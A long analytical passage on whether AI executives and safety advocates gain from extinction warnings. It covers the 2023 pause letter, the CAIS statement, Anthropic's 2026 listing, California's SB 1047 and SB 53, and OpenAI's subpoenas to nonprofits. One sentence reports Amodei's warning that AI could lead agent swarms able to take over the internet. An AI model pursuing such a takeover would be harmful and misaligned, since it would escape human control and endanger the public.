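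"Pause Giant AI Experiments" was hostile to the people running the labs, saying that decisions about replacing or outnumbering humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But it also relied on those leaders' statements. It cited interviews with Altman and Hassabis to show that the top labs acknowledged the danger. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might become important "at some point" and responded, "That point is now." An executive's admission of danger helps an advocate a lot because it seems to go against the executive's interest, but a listener who distrusts the executive may come to distrust the advocate's case as well.

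Some of the letter's strongest critics wanted the labs restrained. The letter had cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models in its first footnote. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on that paper replied within days, objecting that talk of all-powerful machines exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from harms the companies were already causing. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre to enforce it.

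Musk was the best-known signatory, and his motives are the easiest to question. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about three weeks before the letter came out. By July he had launched the company publicly, saying it would try to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction (Fortune, 2023). A ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI but barely affected xAI, which had no model and could have spent the six months catching up. Musk had also been warning about AI for nearly a decade, so he may have meant what he signed. There is no good way to separate the two motives.

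Musk did not write the pause letter, but newspapers attached his name to it. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, reprinted it in full, crediting the Future of Life Institute as the author, under the headline *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). Thousands of people with no rival company had signed the letter, but a reader who later heard about xAI could reasonably conclude that the pause had been Musk's scheme.

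### Altman asks the Senate for licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also proposed that independent experts audit the models, and said the rules should leave room for small companies and open-source developers working below the threshold.

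Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of OpenAI who had signed the March letter, testified beside him. Marcus also wanted a new agency and a safety review before companies released powerful models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, which was behind in the AI race, was the only company witness who resisted a new regulator. Viewers saw a lab chief and one of his critics ask for much the same thing.

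They agreed less than it appeared. When a senator raised the pause letter, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start within six months, but that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length. Under a licensing scheme, a company that met the conditions could continue its work, which a pause would not allow. The charge that Altman sought regulatory capture rests mostly on this hearing, where he asked the government to decide who could build systems like his. He could reasonably expect OpenAI to be among the first to qualify, and the small companies he wanted to spare would have needed a licence once they caught up.

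Eight days later, while Altman spoke at University College London, a handful of protesters outside called on him to stop building AGI.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. None of the three lab chiefs had signed the March letter. Fortune compared the two texts that month and pointed out that Altman had faulted the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that the new statement avoided that objection by not mentioning a pause.

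| | March letter | May statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, job losses, machines that replace people, loss of control over civilisation | Extinction |
| What the signatories asked for | A halt of at least six months, then new safety rules, regulators and liability | Treatment of extinction risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
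| What a lab would have to do | Stop training its next model | Nothing specific |
| Lab chiefs who signed | Musk | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
| Notable absences | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton | Musk and Meta's leaders |

Bengio and Russell signed both. So did Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, a company best known for generating images. Two co-founders of xAI signed the May statement, though Musk did not.

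The organisers deliberately kept the text short. According to their introduction, they wanted to "open up discussion" and let experts and the public see how many others shared the worry. The sentence did not commit signatories to any remedy, so people who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign alongside people who were selling it. This made the list of names more impressive but hid the signatories' main disagreement, which was whether the companies should stop.

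The organisers were proud of the mixture. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety described "a historic coalition of AI experts" and listed the chief executives of the top labs first among the notable signatories, above the textbook authors and Turing Award winners. This was a sensible way to get press coverage, because few journalists before May 2023 would have covered a nonprofit's one-sentence statement on extinction, and the executives' names showed that concern about it was no longer a fringe opinion. But it also gave critics their best evidence that lab leaders and safety advocates were one camp.

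Journalists followed the organisers' lead. Deutsche Welle ran the story as *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), although its first sentence listed researchers before executives. The Decoder's headline, *Existential risk: AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*, grouped all the signatories as one elite. ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, went furthest. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, its reporter wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". More than 100 professors of AI had signed, along with climate scientists, philosophers and a former president of Estonia, and most of them had never created an AI product.

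These are only a few headlines, and nobody seems to have measured the coverage as a whole, but the editors' choices are easy to understand. Altman was famous that spring and most of the professors were not, and a warning from the maker of ChatGPT is more surprising than one from a philosopher. That surprise also invites the suspicion that he has something to sell. On the day the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That was a fair question about Altman, but Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement too. Three years later, Kayser-Bril was still crediting the whole statement to company chiefs.

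### LeCun and Ng in October 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two of the best-known figures in the field made accusations against the companies that same week.

Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on X of lobbying on a massive scale and attempting "regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was arguing with Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. LeCun said that if their campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he thought would be a catastrophe.

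LeCun's version of the charge is more careful than many later ones, because he accused the three executives of acting for gain but the advocates only of helping them by mistake. He also had an interest of his own. He worked for Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model for others to use and adapt that July, so the restrictions he feared would have hurt his employer. A reader who discounts Amodei's words because of Anthropic's interests should discount LeCun's for the same reason.

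Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were creating fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for licensing, which he considered a very bad idea. Ng did not single out Altman, whom he had taught at Stanford, and said he could not read Altman's mind.

Hinton replied on X that Ng was calling the danger a big-tech conspiracy, and said he had left Google to speak freely about it. His case refutes the idea that the fear exists only because companies profit from it. The two men were partly arguing about different questions, though, because Ng was also making a narrower point about lobbyists, who could exploit a fear that Hinton sincerely holds.

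Less than three weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work, and many people assumed that fear of AI lay behind the decision, though the board never gave that as its reason. The headline of Lichtenberg's 2023 article for Fortune called Marc Andreessen, whose June essay had described chief executives seeking a protected cartel, "furious at the AI 'doomer' movement". Altman was back within days. Although he had signed a warning about extinction from AI in May, many of the warning's opponents now saw him as a victim of the people who believed it.

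### Who signed the call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It was nearly as short as the May 2023 statement, but this time it contained a demand that would force the leading labs to give up their stated goal.

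Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, within weeks, tens of thousands of others. Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Suleyman, who now ran Microsoft's AI division, had not signed. She also noted the absence of David Sacks. Neither Hassabis nor Zuckerberg is among the signatories the institute publicised, and it would almost certainly have included them if they had signed. So there is no evidence that the head of any frontier lab signed.

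Mostaque came closest to being an exception. He signed all three texts, the last after he had left Stability AI, though the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, still listed him among "AI company executives". The newsletter also reported that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the demand, which their chiefs had not.

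The executives' absence does not prove that they lied in 2023. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that a prohibition is unworkable, or that it would leave the field to less careful developers, which is roughly what Altman told Musk in 2015. Even Russell played down how much he was asking for, saying in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. But if the capture charge were right, lab chiefs would support rules that keep competitors out. A prohibition would have stopped their own companies first, so on this text, at least, the advocates were asking for something the executives did not want.

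The organisers had also stopped seeking the labs' support. In the same announcement, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, accused AI corporations of racing to build machines "designed to replace people", against the wishes of the public. The Center for AI Safety, however, told its newsletter readers that the new call built on earlier letters, including its own 2023 statement, which the lab leaders had signed.

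Some headlines still suggested that AI company leaders had joined the call to halt superintelligence development. In AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), "AI giants" may have meant Hinton and Bengio, but many readers would take it to mean the companies. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) pointed more clearly to company leaders, although the people who led the companies building such AI had not signed. Amodei did sign a joint statement in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that it called for neither a stop nor a pause.

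## What each group gains and loses when its warnings are believed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the price the first investors paid, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together held about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion, or about $21 billion each on average, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nobody who campaigns from outside the labs has a comparable financial stake in what the public thinks of AI, so critics who question motives are right to start with the executives. But a large stake gives an executive a reason to warn about AI only if the warnings increase its value, and critics seldom check whether they do.

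### Anthropic's listing

Reports of Anthropic's value ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion because the share price moved so much on the first day. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, and the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported a closing price of just over $97, which works out at roughly $1.75 trillion.

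On 1 June, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). Its expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If warnings of catastrophe sell shares, the valuation should have risen after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for pacing in September. Anthropic's quarterly growth had also slowed from 145% to 45%, and its rivals were cutting prices, which probably explains more of the fall than anything Amodei wrote. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the warnings cost Anthropic money, but it gives little support to the idea that they worked as advertising.

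Investors were mostly unconcerned. Two days after Amodei's essay, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the listing was still on course. He noted that Anthropic's top rival had made similar pledges and that models already on sale could still earn plenty of revenue. He also relayed two cynical reasons to buy. Pacing could cut Anthropic's spending on computing, and anyone who believes the company is pursuing regulatory capture should probably want to own it.

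A warning about extinction in particular may hardly move a share price, because investors would lose everything whichever assets they held. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors do have reason to care about smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that leads to lawsuits and a hurried new law.

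Anthropic's prospectus gives a better view of what the company thinks will attract investors. If the hype charge were right, its warnings should be strongest there. Of its 335 pages, 93 cover risks to the business, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced systems without enough safeguards "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But thezvi, who worries about extinction himself and read the document closely, thought it played the danger down. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Amodei is much blunter elsewhere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include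 human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that talking about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic for five years because it marked the company out as the careful lab, but that doing so in a prospectus is riskier because the company can be held liable for what it tells investors. This is only partly right, because shareholders sue over risks that a company left out and hardly ever because it warned them too much. Lawyers therefore put in everything, and Jay Ritter, a specialist on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. The inclusion of extinction is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

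### What else a warning does for a lab

A reputation for caution probably helps with customers. Anthropic courts businesses by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Much of the growth comes from companies that use its Claude models to write software and do office work. These customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak data. Believing that AI might end the world gives them little extra reason to buy one, and it could put a cautious buyer off.

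Anthropic has lost its largest potential customer because of the same reputation. The Pentagon designated the company a security risk after it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the dispute. It also expects its views to hurt it in Washington. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company described as possible: investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic added that it would probably keep speaking out. Those who believe the capture charge can answer that the company is tolerating a hostile administration in the hope of a friendlier one. That may be so, but if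 Gavin Baker is right, the alarm also increases opposition to the data centres that Anthropic needs.

Warnings also attract recruits, but those recruits then hold the company to its word. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had left within the year, by September.

Warnings may also make a lab easier to sue. A company that has said for years that its product could cause a disaster will struggle to argue in court that the disaster was unforeseeable. Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophe, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either, so the company might have to pay for much of it.

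Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who don't take them. According to thezvi, it also said that it would not limit the pace of its work unilaterally, beyond letting in outside evaluators, and claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself. Anthropic therefore gains more from a rule that binds every company than from a promise that binds only itself, whether Amodei fears AI or only competition from OpenAI.

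Anthropic's founders could in theory ignore the pressure. They hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety. But since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argued that investors should ask whether the company would keep its power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. The answer is unknown because Anthropic has not yet publicly missed one.

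Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, applied the capture charge to the listing itself. He argued that Anthropic had not reached $1.5 trillion "simply by out-innovating its rivals" and that it had used fear to turn Washington against open models. Anthropic does have a motive. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and open models handled more than half the text traffic on one developer platform, Vercel, in August, up from 13% in April. Amodei's campaign to stop China buying advanced chips would hurt companies like Moonshot, so on this policy his commercial interest matches his stated fears. But Anthropic's sales rose from $787 million to $11.6 billion a quarter in a year when nothing stopped customers from using open models, so fear of what Washington might do can't account for much of that growth.

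### Most technology executives play the danger down

In late 2024, Garrison Lovely published *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in Obsolete. He had collected public statements by leaders of the largest technology companies about whether AI could cause human extinction. Elon Musk was the only current leader of one of these companies who had said outright that AI could threaten human existence. If talk of extinction were good for business, executives across the industry should be spreading it. The table compares some of the other leaders' statements with what their companies had at stake.

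| Executive | What he said about the danger | His company's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | In June 2023, that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving | Large investor in OpenAI; sells computing |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | In 2018, that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped | Shareholder in Anthropic; sells computing |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | In 2023, that AI was no different from how microwaves work | Sells chips to nearly every lab |
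| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | In April 2024, that nothing due in the next year came close to such risks | Trained and released open models |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | In April 2023, that people could at some point lose control of the technology | Owns DeepMind; shareholder in Anthropic |
| Tim Cook, Apple | In June 2023, called for regulation but did not address extinction | Sells devices |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, and he did so without frightening people. The company's value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

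There are exceptions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023. Nadella had been less dismissive that February, when he told an interviewer that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Even so, Lovely's survey is enough to refute the broadest version of the hype charge, that the technology industry as a whole invented the extinction story to promote itself.

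A narrower version is harder to refute this way, because the companies in the table don't all sell what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Nvidia would lose sales if governments limited the training of large models, and Meta would have suffered from restrictions on open ones. Their leaders had reasons to play the danger down, just as LeCun did. Amazon and Google are a better test because they own part of Anthropic and would gain if alarm increased its value, yet Bezos called the danger overhyped and Pichai only touched on it. One reader of Lovely's essay suggested that big companies might support both positions, with Microsoft's GitHub defending open-source software while OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, argued that the most powerful models were too dangerous to release openly. That could explain Nadella, but not why Bezos would play down the danger if alarm about it was supposed to make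 him money.

Lovely also argued that the founders who had warned of AI's dangers were saying less about them as their companies grew. Altman's September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence named job disruption as its only specific downside. A month later, Amodei published 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly because people thought of him as a doomer. Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors and lawyers and, above all, to fear of regulation, but allowed that the founders might have changed their minds.

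The trend didn't last for Amodei. In September 2026, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. By Lovely's reasoning, the run-up to a listing was the worst possible time for such a warning.

### Advocates

Advocates also gain when people believe them, because an organisation can raise more money once more people share its fear, but the sums are far smaller. MIRI's budget was about $1 million in 2015. In December 2025, three months after its leaders published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it opened its first public fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or more than $6 million every hour.

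The Future of Life Institute is the exception among the nonprofits because it had no need to scare donors to stay open. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital tokens worth about $665 million on paper at the time, two years before it published the pause letter. But a reserve that large can make a group careless, because it can keep campaigning for years without persuading anyone new.

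An advocate's salary is less likely to keep her from changing her mind if she could earn more elsewhere. A machine learning researcher at a nonprofit is usually giving up a much higher salary, along with shares, at a lab. For an organiser or writer with no technical training, the nonprofit may well be the best job available, so critics have more reason to suspect that her salary influences her views.

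Books pay less than critics tend to assume. If a book sold 100,000 hardbacks at $30 with a typical royalty of 10 to 15%, two co-authors would share $300,000 to $450,000. That is good money for a year or two of work, but most books sell far fewer copies, and a person who wanted to get rich from AI in the 2020s had easier options.

Attention and standing matter more and are harder to measure. Coxon's thread reached more people in a few days than most academics reach in their lives. Ng described the habits of raising the alarm for praise and sticking to a public position, which are hard to resist among people who all think the danger is severe. An advocate who changed her mind after 20 years would have to justify those years to friends and donors.

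Yudkowsky is the obvious person to suspect of this, but his record is mixed. He founded his institute, now called MIRI, to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible, then decided within a few years that it would probably be deadly. In 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the main research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, which organisations that depend on donations rarely volunteer. But in neither case did he conclude that AI was safer than he had thought, and that is the hardest change of mind for someone in his position.

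Advocates bear hardly any of the harm if governments stop AI development and the danger turns out to have been small. That harm falls on people who would have had better medicines sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, spoke about this on the day of the listing. A pause activist loses no more from the delay than anybody else, and may never learn that it was unnecessary. This seems a better objection to activists than the one about their salaries, because it gives even completely sincere activists a reason to be too confident.

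### Four outcomes

A speaker's gains also depend on how governments respond once they believe the warning. The table below covers four possible responses. Under disclosure rules, developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Under licensing, they need a government's permission to train or release powerful models. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and details such as exemptions for small companies could change them.

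| Outcome | Leading lab | Smaller lab | Investor in open models | Pause group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | Free to grow, but rivals can undercut it or cause a scandal that hurts everyone | Free to catch up | Best outcome | Fails, though continued fear may bring in donations |
| Disclosure rules | Small cost, since it already publishes much of this | Noticeable cost unless the law exempts it | Small cost, mostly paperwork | Slight gain, and more evidence to campaign with |
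| Licensing | May gain, since it can afford approval, but its own releases slow down too | Waits longer and pays more in proportion to its size | Probably the worst outcome, because nobody can recall a model once it is public | Partial gain, with a risk that politicians consider the problem solved |
| Halt to training | Loses the growth its share price assumes, but may keep its lead | Can't catch up, but can stop spending on the race | Loses future models; existing ones stay useful | Gets what it asked for |

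A company that warns about AI to win protection should therefore want rules strict enough to hurt its competitors but mild enough that it can carry on, which makes licensing the most attractive option. It should also resist a halt. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, and investors pay that much only for a business they expect to become many times larger.

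Altman fits this pattern. He asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences, argued against a pause of fixed length, and has never signed a call for a prohibition. Anthropic fits it less neatly, because the laws it has backed are mostly disclosure rules that exempt small developers, but it also opposes a halt. A sincere executive could behave the same way, for the reason Altman gave Musk in 2015, so although the capture charge predicts this behaviour, the behaviour can't show that the charge is true.

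We learn more when a group's demands don't fit the pattern of self-interest than when they do. Pause groups ask for the one outcome in the table that a company seeking protection should fight, and they know the labs oppose them. A pause would also leave much of their own staff with nothing to campaign for, although a group risks little by asking for something nobody expects to happen. This test is less useful for a group like Encode, which wants the same moderate rules as Anthropic. A critic who suspects Encode has to look at who funds it.

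With executives, it helps to look for burdens they accept that their competitors don't. Amodei's promise to let in outside evaluators was briefly one, until Altman matched it.

### Could a halt protect the leader?

A halt would stop every company, so it could also preserve their current ranking. A lab that is ahead and expects to be overtaken therefore has the strongest motive to call for one. Yeni Şafak noted that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept its lead for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it has to keep releasing better ones to keep its customers. If no company could release a better model, Anthropic could save the money it spends on training and keep selling the models it has.

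A halt would be less attractive to Anthropic than it sounds. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If the halt bound American companies but not Chinese ones, Anthropic would lose its lead within months. If it bound everyone, Anthropic would keep its lead, but in a market where prices were collapsing. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, and without new models to charge more for, little would stop it from falling further. Anthropic would also still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, though it could use some of that capacity to serve customers.

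Who gains from a halt also depends on its design. The March 2023 letter proposed a ceiling at GPT-4, which would have stopped the leader while letting companies below it, such as xAI, catch up. A ban on every large training run would keep the companies behind from closing the gap. PauseAI's proposal to halt the training of the most powerful general systems is closer to a ceiling, so it would shrink the leader's advantage over time.

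A self-interested lab should welcome almost no halt except a short, worldwide ban on all large training runs, imposed while the lab is narrowly ahead. If the head of such a lab asked for one, the timing would deserve scrutiny.

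## How the two groups have fought over regulation

Since 2024, American state legislators have written several bills that apply to the largest AI developers and exempt almost everyone else. If the charge of regulatory capture is right, the leading labs should have welcomed at least some of them. Most labs and advocacy groups made their positions public. A company's letter about a bill is better evidence of what it wants than an interview about the future of humanity, though companies also lobby in private and through trade associations.

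### SB 1047 (California, 2024)

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill along with Encode and Economic Security California Action, which mostly works on economic policy. In California, sponsors are outside groups that help draft a bill and campaign for it. The bill required developers to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down, and to take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly every start-up.

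OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that such rules should be federal and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. This is consistent with Altman's request to the Senate fifteen months earlier, which also favoured federal rules, but SB 1047 required no licence and was milder than what he had proposed.

Google and Meta also objected, and Meta feared that it would be liable for what other people did with its open models. Investors fought hardest. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) recalls that some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed this among many misrepresentations of the bill. The rumour grew out of a clause under which a developer who lied to the state about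 its safety measures could have faced a perjury charge. Legislators removed the clause that August.

In July, Anthropic, the lab closest to the advocates, said it would support their bill only if Wiener changed it. Among other things, it wanted to remove the state's power to sue a developer for poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of the changes, which weakened the bill. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Musk was the only lab head who said plainly that California should probably pass the bill, although xAI would have had to comply with it.

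Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported California's SB 1047, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

This is hard to reconcile with the capture charge. A bill that would have burdened big developers and spared small ones came from advocacy groups, and three of the five frontier labs tried to stop it. The labs probably feared lawsuits more than they wanted protection from competitors, which means they were not using the advocates to get this law.

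### SB 53 (California, 2025)

After the veto, a group of academics advising Newsom at his request recommended transparency rules. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Encode again co-sponsored, largely followed their approach. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report when they release or substantially change a model. They must also report critical safety incidents and their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the full set of duties. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for disasters, and legislators dropped a plan for outside audits before the final vote.

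Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. Google did not endorse it, and trade groups for large technology companies opposed it. Meta called it a positive step only after Newsom had signed it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI bills of this kind could violate the constitutional limits on state regulation of trade across state borders.

OpenAI's position on the bill is disputed. During negotiations, it wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. In the view of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, this could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Kwon said that OpenAI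 "did not oppose" the bill and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. He added that OpenAI had been among the first to sign the EU code and was one of the few labs testing its models with the US and British governments.

Those are roughly the conditions that OpenAI had asked California to accept in place of the state's own law. OpenAI would still have had to follow the other rules, so Kwon's word "harmonization" has some basis. But OpenAI was not neutral, because it asked for an exemption it already qualified for. According to Zeff, OpenAI's policy staff lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules.

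### OpenAI's subpoenas

By the time Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode for all its documents about the bill. OpenAI subpoenaed its critics as part of Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company. Each side in an American lawsuit can subpoena people outside the case for documents or testimony.

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. On 19 August 2025, his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal papers. The same month, a sheriff's deputy interrupted Calvin's dinner to serve him a subpoena. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Calvin was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Each man received one subpoena for his organisation and another in his own name.

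At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Besides Encode and the Midas Project, they included the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had organised a petition asking California's attorney general to block the restructuring (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). Most had no part in Musk's lawsuit, though Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments.

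thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted the nine requests that OpenAI made to Encode. Most concerned Musk and ranged from his role in founding Encode to any donations he had made. Some also covered Meta and Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to recruit for a bid to buy OpenAI. Three went well beyond that:

- the identity of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it;
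- all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Another recipient, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer a request for everything it held on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

Kwon published his reasons after Calvin went public on 10 October. He said that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with people who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas routine and said that "all documents" is standard language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of who really paid them.

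The nonprofits denied that Musk funded them. Calvin said that Encode had never spoken to him. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked, he would gladly have replied "man I wish", and noted that the Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon had suggested that the Midas Project was suspiciously new, and Johnston replied that he had founded it 19 months earlier. Johnston had also said that Musk ran xAI so badly that he made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

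Encode filed an objection and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to produce the rest. Kwon also says that "Discovery is now closed", meaning the lawsuit's evidence-gathering stage had ended.

No ruling on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits has come to light. The closest came in August 2025, when a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a federal magistrate judge then blocked further demands about the bid and any involvement by Meta. That decision covered only part of what OpenAI wanted from the nonprofits, and it did not concern SB 53.

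Some of OpenAI's questions were reasonable. Encode had sided with Musk in court, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Kwon also noted that the subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53, which suggests that OpenAI's lawyers were not asking every critic about the bill. But to ask about Musk's money, OpenAI did not need every document that a three-person nonprofit held about a state law OpenAI was lobbying on. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

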